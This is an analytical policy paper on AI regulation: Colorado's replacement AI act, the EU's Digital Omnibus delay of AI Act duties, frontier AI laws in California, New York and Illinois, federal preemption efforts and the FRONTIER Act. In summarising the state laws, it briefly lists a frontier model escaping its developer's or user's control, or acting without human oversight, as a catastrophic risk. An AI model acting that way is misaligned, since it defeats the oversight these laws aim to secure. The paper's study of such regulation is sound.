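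Job applicants rejected with the help of software can still find out why, correct mistakes in the data and ask a human to reconsider. But the act no longer requires anyone to check in advance whether the software rejects qualified women more often than qualified men, which an applicant can't learn from her own case. Existing discrimination law still applies, and the new act is stricter than the old one in at least one respect. According to Holland & Knight (2026), it voids contract terms that would make another company pay for a firm's own discriminatory use of the technology.

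Polis and much of the technology industry regarded the 2024 act as unworkable. Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* reports that many companies had warned it would lead firms to avoid doing business in Colorado. It describes the new act as the result of several years of negotiation with groups that wanted more regulation. The votes support this account, as does the fact that Senator Robert Rodriguez was a prime sponsor of both acts.

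Groups that wanted more regulation also had reason to see the bill as a retreat. Legislators introduced it four days after the court's order, and it removed the duty that xAI and the Justice Department had attacked. Efforts to amend the act were under way before the suit, so the suit can't be the bill's only cause. The suit may have made the act's supporters more willing to compromise, because a court could have struck down the whole act. The seven votes against the bill don't measure how many legislators considered it a retreat, because some of the seven may have wanted even less regulation.

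### The approvals an EU amendment needs

With few exceptions, only the Commission can propose an EU law, including one that amends or repeals an existing law. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments, can ask for a proposal. The Commission can refuse but must explain why, according to the Council of the EU's *The ordinary legislative procedure*. The Commission can therefore protect a law by doing nothing, much as a committee chair can in Congress.

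For a proposal to become law, Parliament and the Council must adopt the same text. At first reading, Parliament needs only a majority of votes cast. If the Council then adopts a different version, Parliament needs an absolute majority, currently 361 of 720 members, to amend or reject it (European Parliament, *The Ordinary Legislative Procedure*). In practice, negotiators from both bodies and the Commission usually agree on a text in private meetings called trilogues before the formal votes.

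The Council decides by qualified majority, which the Council of the EU's *Qualified majority* defines as 55 percent of member states (15 of 27) representing at least 65 percent of the EU's population. An abstention counts as a vote against. Blocking a law takes at least four states, so Germany, France and Italy cannot do it alone, even though they have almost half the EU's population.

### The Digital Omnibus

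The AI Act became law in August 2024, more than three years after the Commission proposed it, but its duties were to begin in stages. The strictest duties for companies that build AI systems apply to two kinds of high-risk system. One is used for sensitive purposes listed in the act, such as hiring or deciding who gets credit. The other is part of a product that already has its own EU safety rules, such as a medical device, a toy or a lift.

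The Commission proposed amendments on November 19, 2025, in a bill called the Digital Omnibus on AI. Under its proposal, the high-risk duties would begin once the Commission confirmed that technical standards and other compliance tools were available, or on a final date if it had not done so by then. Parliament and the Council both rejected this mechanism and chose fixed dates, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The duties therefore begin without a Commission decision, and any further delay needs another law.

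| Duties | Original start | Start after the 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on the most harmful practices | February 2, 2025 | Unchanged |
| General-purpose AI models | August 2, 2025 | Unchanged |
| High-risk systems for listed purposes | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk systems in regulated products | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |
| Ban on AI systems that make sexual images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | None | December 2, 2026 |

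Parliament adopted its first position in March 2026 by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions, as PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Artificial Intelligence Act* reported. Negotiators reached a deal on May 7. Parliament approved it on June 16 and the Council on June 29. The amendment took effect on July 27, six days before the first group of high-risk duties would have begun. The Omnibus took just over seven months, compared with the average of 13 months that the Northern Ireland Assembly's *The EU law-making process* (2024) gives for EU laws completed at first reading between July 2019 and December 2022.

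For some systems the delay amounts to a permanent exemption. Under the act, a high-risk system that is on the market before the duties begin doesn't have to meet them unless its design later changes significantly. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Union, 2026), the amendment, makes clear that a company can keep selling new copies of the same design. A company that launches a hiring system in October 2027 can therefore sell it indefinitely without meeting the high-risk duties, which would have applied from the first sale under the original date. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by August 2030.

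The amendment also made some later changes easier. Where the safety rules for a product already give equal protection, the Commission must now specify which of the AI Act's duties can be limited. Its decisions may not reduce the overall level of protection. They take effect unless Parliament or the Council objects within three months, whereas normally both bodies would have to vote for such a change.

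### The duties on general-purpose models

The part of the AI Act most relevant to frontier AI covers general-purpose models, including the large language models behind products such as ChatGPT. Developers must document their models and have a policy for respecting copyright. Developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to impose fines since August 2026, dates the Omnibus did not change.

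The Omnibus did change some procedures for compliance and enforcement. The Commission could previously give formal approval to a code of practice that developers can follow to show compliance, but now it only publishes an assessment of whether the code is adequate. The AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models, also gained sole responsibility, with some exceptions, for AI systems whose developer belongs to the same corporate group as the developer of the underlying model. It can inspect such a company's premises, demand access to its systems and impose daily penalties of up to 5 percent of average daily turnover.

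Missing standards were one of the main reasons for delaying the high-risk duties, but general-purpose models had no official standards either. The Commission had not requested any by October 2026, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), a timetable it keeps updated. So a lack of standards was not enough by itself to postpone a duty. The few model developers, most of which have large legal and technical staffs, did have the code of practice to work from. The high-risk rules apply to a far wider range of companies, including makers of medical equipment and recruitment software.

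### Repair or retreat in Europe

The amending regulation presents the delay as a practical necessity. The European standards bodies missed a deadline in April 2025 and then the extended one in August. Many of the national authorities meant to supervise the rules did not yet exist. The EESC's *Digital Omnibus*, an opinion from the EU's advisory committee of employers, workers and other groups, also recommended starting the duties only once standards were available. DIGITALEUROPE (2026), which represents technology companies, called a delay urgent because businesses could not comply "without the missing pieces."

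This case for delay is fairly strong, since the missed deadlines are documented and only one of the standards had appeared by October 2026. But companies can comply with the act without a standard. Following one gives them a legal presumption of compliance, which reduces expense and uncertainty. And national governments themselves had failed to set up the supervisory authorities in time, then voted in the Council for a delay partly justified by that failure.

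EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, concluded in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that the Omnibus weakened the act and would encourage more industry lobbying. It objected that the EU had reopened a compromise that took years to negotiate, and had done so before the act's most important duties began. The European Disability Forum's *EDF Briefing on the AI Omnibus* (2026) said the changes weakened human rights protections and came amid pressure from technology companies and foreign diplomats. The headline of Mukherjee and Meijer's (2025) Reuters report on the Commission's proposal attributed the delay to "Big Tech pushback."

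The shortage of standards explains the new dates better than it explains the other changes. The original act required companies to ensure that staff who work with AI know enough about it, a duty that needed no standard. Companies now only have to take measures to support such learning. The Omnibus also moved machinery from the act's direct scope to separate safety rules. The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital Omnibus is heading in the wrong direction* (2026) argued that the Commission had presented substantive changes as technical ones and had not fully assessed their effects.

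Other critics thought the EU had changed the act too little. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the act's demands on high-risk systems excessive and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real." Her criticism is a reason for caution about the claim that the EU retreated, because most of the high-risk duties are still in the text and will apply in full if the new dates hold.

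### Why the EU moved quickly

The laws may have changed quickly because the players' preferences had moved in the same direction, a deadline put them under pressure to act, and the high-risk duties had no beneficiaries yet to defend them.

There is good evidence that preferences had shifted. The Council's announcement of the new law, republished as EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), traces the law to a 2024 report on European competitiveness by Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank. That November, EU leaders called for a "simplification revolution." The Commission, which could have blocked any amendment by not proposing one, has since led the effort, proposing ten packages to simplify EU law in areas from farming to defense.

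When every player wants to move policy in the same direction, extra veto players do little to protect the existing policy, as the absorption rule implies. Suppose Parliament would ideally delay the duties by 12 months, the Council by 16 and the Commission by 24. Each prefers any delay of up to twice its ideal to no delay, so all three would accept anything up to 24 months. They may argue about the length, but none will block a deal. Once they settle on 16 months, the new date is much harder to change than the old one was, because the Council has what it wants, while Parliament wants an earlier date and the Commission a later one.

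The final vote shows that the players agreed more on the need for a change than on its content. Support in Parliament fell from 569 votes in March to 423, with 57 against and 174 abstentions. HowTheyVote.eu's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) shows that three right-wing groups accounted for 135 of the abstentions, while the Greens, usually among the strongest supporters of digital regulation, voted 35 to 2 in favor. Szczepanski (2026), in *AI Omnibus*, reports that many French members abstained. The deal would still have passed if every abstainer had voted no.

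The deadline is a better explanation for why the EU finished in seven months than general agreement that the rules should be simpler. Delays in lawmaking normally favor the status quo, but here the high-risk duties would begin on August 2 if the EU did nothing. A government that disliked parts of the deal had to compare it with the immediate start of duties that its own regulators were not ready to enforce. The Council's announcement said lawmakers had given the AI proposal "utmost priority" because of the August date.

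The August deadline also affected what lawmakers were willing to argue about. In February, Finland objected to adding new prohibitions because they could push adoption closer to August, according to comments collected in the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Mondaq (2026) reported that negotiators missed an expected agreement in late April because they disagreed about regulated products, but they settled the matter by May 7. DIGITALEUROPE had wanted the EU to pass the delay separately and take more time over the rest, warning that combining them would force lawmakers to choose "urgency over quality." The rush frustrated both industry, which wanted more time to loosen the act further, and rights groups, which wanted more scrutiny to protect it.

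A comparison within the EU supports the deadline explanation. The Commission's November package also contained a bill on data rules, which went to the same Parliament and Council but had no August deadline. When the AI bill passed in June, EDRi still saw the fight over the data bill as yet to come. A general preference for simpler rules applied to both bills, so it can't by itself explain why the AI bill moved faster. The comparison is imperfect, because the data bill touched privacy law and was probably more controversial.

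The deadline also helps explain Colorado's timing. CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* reported that legislators had been trying to revise the act since 2024. Their difficulty resembled that of congressional Republicans, who agreed on repealing the Affordable Care Act but not on what should replace it. Colorado's legislators passed a postponement as one start date approached and a replacement when the next was weeks away. By then the court's order had made waiting less risky, but the court could lift it, and the legislative session was about to end.

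### A law before it applies

Repealing a law takes the same approvals before it takes effect as after, but the law has less political protection before. In May 2026 no one in Colorado had yet used the 2024 act to challenge a rejected loan or job application, so nobody would lose something they already had. Pierson found that voters punish that kind of loss most. Congress was similarly more willing in 1989 to give up the Medicare benefits that had not started than those that had.

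The EU's choices mostly fit this pattern, in that duties already in force were safer. The EU delayed the high-risk duties that had not begun and left the bans and the general-purpose model duties in place. But the Digital Omnibus weakened the duty to train staff, which had applied since February 2025. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an independent guide to the act, is therefore only nearly right to conclude that the EU rolled back nothing already in force.

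It is harder to show that missing beneficiaries were the reason. The general-purpose model duties survived, even though ordinary people would notice no benefit from them. The high-risk duties might not have gained many defenders even if they had begun on time, because someone whom a biased hiring system would have rejected doesn't know that the law helped. Organized defenders such as EDRi and the European Disability Forum existed well before the duties began, but they lost. Lawmakers could easily picture the victims of the sexual images covered by the new ban, and that ban passed in the same bill that delayed the high-risk duties.

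Companies' sunk costs may do more than beneficiaries to keep a law in place. A business that has already paid to comply with a rule gains less from its removal, and may not want competitors to escape the same expense. Developers of general-purpose models had been subject to their duties for almost a year when the EU settled the Omnibus. Many companies subject to the high-risk duties had good reason to put off spending, because the standards were missing and, from November 2025, the Commission was proposing a delay. A distant start date can weaken a law in this way, because doubt about whether the law will take effect discourages the preparations that would make it easier to keep.

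If most of the standards are still missing in autumn 2027, businesses could again argue that they can't reasonably comply by December. The Commission, Parliament and the Council would all have to agree again to postpone the duties, and if any one of them refused, the duties would begin. A postponement would also permanently exempt every high-risk system that private companies launched in the meantime and did not significantly change.

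## State frontier AI laws and the attempts to override them

Colorado's 2024 act would have applied to any company that used AI in important decisions about people. California, New York and Illinois have written narrower laws that cover only the most severe harms and apply to the few companies that build frontier models. Since 2025, President Trump and Republican leaders in Congress have tried to override state AI laws in general. Their efforts have not ended any of these three laws, but changes in how companies train models may weaken all of them without any change to the text.

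### What the three laws require

Each law addresses catastrophic risk, meaning the risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

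Governor Gavin Newsom signed the California Legislature's *SB 53* in September 2025, a year after he vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047. The law requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. They must also publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from models they use internally. Smaller frontier developers have lighter duties, but they too must report serious incidents and may not punish safety staff who report dangers.

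New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in June 2025. It would have barred developers from releasing models that posed certain risks (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December with amendments to follow, and in March 2026 she signed the final version, which drops the ban and repeats much of California's wording. She could have vetoed the original bill, so legislators had reason to accept her terms. The final version also creates an office in the state's financial regulator. The office can add reporting requirements and is funded by large developers (New York State Senate, 2026).

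Illinois went further with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026. The law firm Wilson Sonsini calls it the first state AI law to make companies hire independent auditors. The *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as the state Senate passed it, requires annual audits and forbids developers to tie an auditor's pay to the result.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
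|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; frameworks and audits a year later |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year |
| Maximum fine | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| Training needed to count as a frontier model | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations |

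*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a center-right think tank, compares the laws and argues that mandatory transparency is the right place to start because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. This approach also limits opposition. According to SB 53's findings, the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, so the law mostly requires them to keep promises they had already made.

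### How federalism changes the count

Repealing SB 53 would require approval from both chambers of California's legislature and the governor. Repealing all three laws state by state would require nine such approvals, three in each state. A large developer would gain little from the repeal of only one or two. Each law applies to any company whose models people in the state can use, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring in *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, so a company freed from California's law would still have to produce much the same documents for New York and Illinois.

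Within a single legislature, repealing a law takes the same approvals as passing it, but federalism gives supporters of frontier AI rules an advantage. They had to win in only one state to impose duties on every major developer, whereas opponents would have to win in every state that has such a law.

The nine approvals needed to repeal the laws in all three states probably protect them less than nine independent approvals would. Democrats held the governorship and both chambers in each state when the laws passed, and the same companies lobby in all three capitals. If leading Democrats came to see the laws as a mistake, repeal in one state would make repeal in the others more likely.

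Congress could also preempt all three state laws at once, which would take the House, usually 60 senators, and the president. Suppose, for illustration, that each state had a one-in-ten chance of repealing its law over the next decade, independently of the others, and Congress had a one-in-five chance of preempting them all. The chance of three separate repeals would be one in 1,000, so almost all the risk of losing all three would come from Congress. A fourth state law would therefore add little protection by itself. It could still help indirectly by giving more senators a law from home to defend, as the Medicaid expansion did for some Republicans.

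### The moratorium and the defense bill

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. To satisfy the Byrd rule, which applies to reconciliation bills like this one, Senate Republicans turned the ban into a condition on federal broadband money.

Senator Ted Cruz of Texas tried to soften the measure to win over his colleagues, according to the Cato Institute's *States Remain AI Regulatory Leader*. But on July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it, on a motion by another Republican, Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee. Blackburn argued that Congress shouldn't stop states from protecting children until it had passed its own protections, and said Congress had shown it "cannot legislate on emerging technology."

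Veto points explain very little of the moratorium's defeat. Republicans controlled both chambers and the White House, and opponents didn't need a filibuster. As with Reagan's Social Security plan in 1981, the proposal failed because hardly anyone in the Senate would vote for it. But more senators probably supported preemption than the vote suggests. Once Cruz's compromise had failed, those senators gained nothing by voting for a provision that was sure to lose.

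State legislators kept pursuing frontier AI bills after the vote. Within weeks, Scott Wiener, the California senator who had written SB 1047, added transparency requirements for frontier developers to SB 53. A Republican in Michigan had also recently introduced a frontier safety bill.

Late in 2025, Republican leaders considered adding preemption of state AI laws to the annual defense bill. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than six decades, and members who dislike one item may not want to hold up the whole bill over it, so a measure that couldn't pass alone can pass as part of it. But the final text usually needs support from both parties, and Republicans disagreed among themselves about overriding the states. The leaders dropped the idea in early December. Hayden (2026), in *Patchwork or Consensus*, counts this as the second failed attempt at preemption in Congress.

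### The executive order of December 2025

Trump then acted alone, signing an order on December 11 that told the attorney general to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The Commerce Department was to list the laws it considered most burdensome, and states with such laws could lose some of the money left over from a federal broadband program. Other agencies were to see whether they could attach similar conditions to their own grants. The order also called for a proposal for a national law.

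A president can't void a state law simply by issuing an executive order. The Constitution, federal statutes and treaties override conflicting state laws, but an executive order does so only if it rests on a power that the Constitution or Congress gave the president. No statute lets the president cancel state AI laws. The task force therefore has to persuade a judge that a state law violates the Constitution or conflicts with an existing federal law.

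Opponents could argue that a state law interferes with commerce between states. The Supreme Court made that argument harder to win in 2023, when it upheld a California law against selling pork from pigs kept in very small spaces, even though most of the affected farms were in other states. A free speech argument may be stronger, because SB 53 makes companies publish statements about risk. In 2024 a federal appeals court found that California had probably violated the First Amendment by making social media companies report how they handled categories such as hate speech. Courts are usually more willing to accept required disclosures that are factual and uncontroversial, and the two sides would dispute whether a company's assessment of catastrophic risk qualifies.

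The funding conditions also have legal limits. Congress decides what federal money is for, so an agency can't add a condition that the statute doesn't allow. The Supreme Court held in the 2012 Medicaid case that even Congress can't use funding conditions to coerce states. But a state may not want to spend two years in court to recover a grant, so even an unlawful threat can influence it.

The litigation has had its clearest result so far in Colorado, where the Justice Department joined xAI's suit and the legislature replaced the act within weeks. That success would not be easy to repeat against the three frontier laws, because none of them contains the duty to prevent discrimination that the department challenged.

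The order did not deter New York or Illinois. Hochul signed the RAISE Act days after Trump signed the order, as the law firm Jones Walker noted, and Illinois passed a stricter law the following summer. In June, Levy (2026) reported in the Associated Press article *Trump tried to block state AI regulations, but some states are forging ahead* that states were increasingly regulating AI. Legislators had retreated from broad bills to more targeted ones, which Levy attributes to governors vetoing or derailing the broad ones rather than to the federal threats. A December report from CCIA (2026), a technology industry association, also found that state regulation was expanding and had drawn interest from both parties.

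These enactments show that the order's threat to grants was not enough to stop states whose leaders wanted a law and were willing to oppose Trump. The number of bills the order prevented is harder to determine, because a legislator who quietly drops a bill to protect a grant leaves little evidence. In March 2026 the White House published a framework asking Congress to preempt state AI laws, so the administration still needed the statute that Congress had twice failed to pass.

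### One national standard or several state laws

According to UC Davis' *How Does Presidential Order on AI Regulation Affect States?*, Trump argued in his order that 50 different sets of rules would hold back innovation and be especially hard on start-ups. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain in Senator Cantwell’s Frontier AI Framework*, Londono (2026) agrees that a patchwork of state laws is costly and confusing, and says a federal law is worth having only if it replaces them.

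The argument about start-ups is weak against these three laws because their main duties fall on companies with more than $500 million in revenue. The laws are also similar, which lowers compliance costs. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) calls their definitions of catastrophic risk "virtually identical." A developer that reports every incident within 72 hours will meet all three general deadlines, although it may still have to file separate reports with three agencies.

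Following the strictest state's rules everywhere is practical only while the states' rules are compatible. A company can't comply with both if one state requires it to publish information that another requires it to keep secret. The practice also raises a democratic objection, because legislators in Illinois effectively set audit policy for people in Texas, who can't vote them out.

States can also copy each other's mistakes. The R Street Institute's *AI Policy Contagion* cites a 2025 California requirement that large platforms label AI-generated content. Newsom asked the legislature to fix it before it took effect, warning of threats to privacy, but the idea had already spread to New York, Florida and Virginia.

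Supporters of state laws value this copying because it lets legislators learn from each other. California tried a broad bill, Newsom vetoed it, and the narrower SB 53 became a model for New York and Illinois. Illinois then added audits, which had been dropped from both earlier laws, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. If the audits, which start in 2028, are expensive and reveal nothing, other states can leave them out. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington research center CSIS, finds signs of a consensus on published safety frameworks, including in bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. A good federal law would be easier to write after a few years of experience with these state laws, though three such similar laws provide limited evidence.

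California and Illinois themselves limit local regulation of frontier AI. SB 53 overrides local rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, and the Illinois act reserves the regulation of frontier models to the state. Legislators in both states evidently accept that having too many regulators can be a problem, even if they don't object to three states regulating frontier AI.

California and New York can also each designate a federal reporting rule at least as strict as their own, and a company that follows it then satisfies the state's reporting duty. Illinois has a similar clause but also requires the federal standard to include equivalent audits. These clauses accommodate a strict federal law but don't help a company that wants weaker rules. The federal bills of 2026 differ in how much state law they would displace.

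Similarity between state laws may protect them politically. Before Hochul signed the RAISE Act, MultiState (2025), which tracks state legislation, suggested that aligned rules in California and New York could better withstand preemption attempts. The complaint that state laws form a patchwork is less convincing when the laws match. But matching laws are also easier for Congress to replace with a single federal version.

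Republican states have also passed AI laws on subjects other than frontier models, and these laws may matter more for votes in Congress. In 2025, two states under Democratic control passed laws on companion chatbots. In 2026, six Democratic and eight Republican states passed such laws or similar ones, according to Tech Policy Press' *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026). A broad preemption bill would threaten these laws too, which gives Republican senators a reason to oppose it. Congress could more easily preempt only SB 53 and its counterparts, because a bill limited to frontier models would leave the chatbot laws in place.

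### How models can fall below the threshold

All three laws apply only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold as in Biden's 2023 order. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. Reinforcement learning, which companies now use heavily, trains a model by rewarding good answers. Because later training counts, a developer can't avoid the laws by splitting one model's training into stages.

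In early December 2026, Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect and a co-founder, wrote that most of the Claude models released that year had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report. Some of these models had advanced the frontier. Anthropic later clarified that the figure included reinforcement learning and other later training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. The laws' broad way of counting compute would therefore not bring these models back above the threshold.

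This is the kind of drift that shrank the TANF grant. Suppose better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability by two-thirds every year. A model that takes 2 × 10²⁶ operations today could be matched next year by one that takes about 7 × 10²⁵, which would fall below the threshold and be exempt without anyone having voted to exempt it.

The laws probably still apply to Anthropic. A reply to the LessWrong post pointed out that McCandlish's statement does not rule out that the company's largest models, such as Mythos and Fable, exceed 10²⁶. A company that has trained even one model above that threshold is a frontier developer and must keep a safety framework for all such models, including any it uses only internally.

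For a model below the threshold, however, SB 53 doesn't require the company to publish a transparency report, and it only encourages the company to report serious incidents. The law's whistleblower protection is broader, covering catastrophic risks from any general-purpose model that a frontier developer builds. An employee could therefore safely warn the attorney general about a model even if the company didn't have to report on it.

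Distillation could widen the gap. A company can train a very large model, keep it for internal use, and release a smaller one trained on its outputs. According to Jones Walker's account, written before the final amendments, the RAISE Act covered models made this way. The final text doesn't mention distillation. It counts the computing used to train and modify the smaller model, but apparently not the computing used to train the larger one.

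Growth in computing, by contrast, could bring many more models under the laws. Crowell & Moring reported that only a handful of models exceeded 10²⁶ operations in 2026, but that analysts expected about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. If those forecasts are right, the laws will cover some models that are no longer near the frontier, and could still miss very capable ones that took less computing to train. The forecasts may be too high, since McCandlish wrote that people often overestimate the computing needed to train Anthropic's models.

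### Who can change the number

None of the three laws lets an agency change the threshold by itself. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by January 1, 2027, whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. New York's new office must include any recommended updates in yearly reports from 2028, and the Illinois law requires the same from 2029. In each state, the legislature would then have to pass a bill and the governor sign it.

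New York's office can write rules to carry out the act and require more reporting, but it probably can't replace a number the legislature wrote into the definition.

California considered a more flexible arrangement in SB 1047. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, the bill would have let a state body revise the definition of a covered model starting in 2027. The body could have responded quickly to news like Anthropic's. But a later governor who opposed the law could have appointed people who would raise the threshold to 10²⁸, making the law ineffective without a vote in the legislature. SB 53 is harder to weaken deliberately than SB 1047 would have been, but it is more vulnerable to drift.

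The yearly reports are a partial remedy because they remind legislators of a question they might otherwise forget. But they don't remove any veto point, and Congress repeatedly extended TANF without ever raising the basic grant.

It is also hard to say what should replace the number. In the Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026), Michelle Lopes Maldonado warns that a broad definition would burden fairly harmless models, while a narrow one would miss dangerous ones. SB 53 directs the Department of Technology to prefer definitions that are simple, that outsiders can verify, and that let a company know before training whether the law will apply. A computing threshold meets the last condition better than a test of abilities, which a company can run only once it has a model. But the threshold is harder to verify than it looks. If outsiders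 have been overestimating the computing used to train Claude models, regulators will have to rely on developers' own figures.

Another possible measure is how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed voluntary limits for AI companies based partly on this measure. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), welcomed the idea of shared measures but pointed out that this one leaves out reinforcement learning, which teaches models to write code and solve science problems. A statute that relied on it alone could become outdated as quickly as one that relies on computing power.

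A developer can also weaken its obligations without any change in technology, because it writes the framework that the law requires it to follow. If it drops a safeguard from the framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, but it doesn't need the state's permission. Fear of bad publicity may discourage developers from doing this. California's attorney general can sue a company for breaking its framework, but not simply for choosing a less demanding one.

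If California lowers its threshold in 2027, New York and Illinois will each have to pass a bill to match it. Until they do, a model might count as a frontier model in California but not in the other two states, which would strengthen the case for Congress to replace all three laws.

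## The FRONTIER Act and the divided government of 2027

The most developed proposal for a federal frontier AI law is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it in July 2026. It would be hard to pass in the Congress that meets in January 2027, and hard for a later Congress to repeal. But some of its main duties would depend on an official in the Commerce Department, so a later president could weaken them without a vote in Congress.

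### Three versions of preemption

Obernolte and Trahan released a first draft, the Great American AI Act, on June 4, two days after Trump signed his order on voluntary reviews. The 269-page draft also covered the workforce, cybersecurity and research, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). For three years it would have overridden state laws that specifically regulated the development of AI models. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that this would override the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, as well as a California law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data.

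Members of both parties opposed the draft. The House Democratic Commission on AI came out against it within hours. Representative Chip Roy, a Texas conservative, called preemption a "non-starter," according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

The July bill was shorter than the June draft, and its preemption was narrower. States could no longer impose new duties on developers concerning catastrophic risk disclosures, outside audits of that risk, or incident reports. They could still protect children, regulate how people use AI, and apply general laws to AI companies. Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group, had opposed the June draft but endorsed the new bill, according to Capitol Releases, which collects congressional press releases. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Americans for Responsible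 Innovation, another advocacy group, acknowledged the improvement but still objected to preemption.

The sponsors narrowed preemption but also removed its three-year limit. States would have regained their powers automatically under the June draft, whereas the July bill would require Congress to pass another law first, so it would be harder to undo.

The text is also ambiguous. It bars "new substantive obligations," which a court could read as sparing laws already in force. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Representative Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets, but courts give the text more weight than a sponsor's summary.

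On November 19, two weeks after Democrats won both chambers, Trahan proposed revisions that would make the federal rules a minimum that states could exceed. Technology companies instead want a single national rulebook, and their trade group CCIA has been arguing for one, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

### What the July bill would require

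The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations as the state laws and sorts developers into three tiers. Any developer that has trained a model above the threshold must publish a report on each new frontier model and notify the Commerce Department of any serious incident within 72 hours.

The second tier covers developers that have spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years and earned more than $50 million. They must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and hire an outside auditor every year to check that they did. Unlike the state laws, which define large developers by revenue alone, this tier would cover a company that spends heavily before it earns much revenue.

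The top tier starts at $10 billion in spending and $5 billion in revenue. Developers in this tier must also hire an "independent verification organization" licensed by the Commerce Department. While the yearly auditor checks whether a company kept its promises, the verifier judges whether those promises are good enough and reports at least every six months. Verification would help close a gap in California's law, which lets a developer weaken its own framework as long as it publishes the change.

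If a verifier recommends corrections, the developer has 14 days to describe its response, and the verifier then gives an opinion on whether that response is adequate. The bill sets no penalty for refusing a recommendation, but it requires Commerce to write rules on when corrective action is mandatory. The strength of this part would depend on those rules.

Commerce could stop a model outright only through an emergency order, after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after at most 45 days. A final order would last 90 days and could be renewed based on new findings. The developer could demand a hearing at which the government would have to justify its order.

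This would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. That clause looks like a response to the letter that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 away from the public in June, although Commerce might get around it by citing another ground, such as the risk of a foreign military using a model. The bill would also bar judges from reviewing a provisional order, except on constitutional questions, until a final order replaced it, and 45 days is more than twice as long as the June controls lasted.

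### Who would have to agree in 2027

A bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in early January must be reintroduced in the next one. On election night, Scripps News' *Democrats win control of U.S. Senate, reclaiming majority from Republicans* (2026) put the new Senate majority at 51 to 49 or better. Senator Hickenlooper's office (2026) wrote in a November letter to the two candidates for majority leader that Democrats could hold as many as 56 seats. Even with every Democrat's support, a bill would need four to nine Republican senators to end debate and 11 to 16 to override a veto, which also requires two-thirds of the House.

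| Player | What it has supported | What stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
| House Democrats | Three of them sponsored the July bill, with its audits and incident reports | Their AI commission opposed the June draft's preemption and duties as a package |
| Senate Democrats | Independent evaluation of leading developers | Rival bills, and disagreement over how far to go |
| Four to nine Senate Republicans | No agreed position | Republican senators blocked two AI safety bills in September |
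| President Trump | A single national standard and voluntary reviews | The White House has been wary of strict requirements |

Independent evaluation has the widest support. Three House Republicans and the three Democrats sponsored it. *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan* (Giella, 2026) reports that Van Hollen, who is challenging Chuck Schumer for the Senate leadership, wants to make it mandatory. He also wants to make developers liable for the risks they create, which the July bill would not do. Some colleagues would go much further, including Bernie Sanders, who has called for a pause on advanced AI, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026). If senators like him voted against a moderate bill because it was too weak, its sponsors would need more Republican votes.

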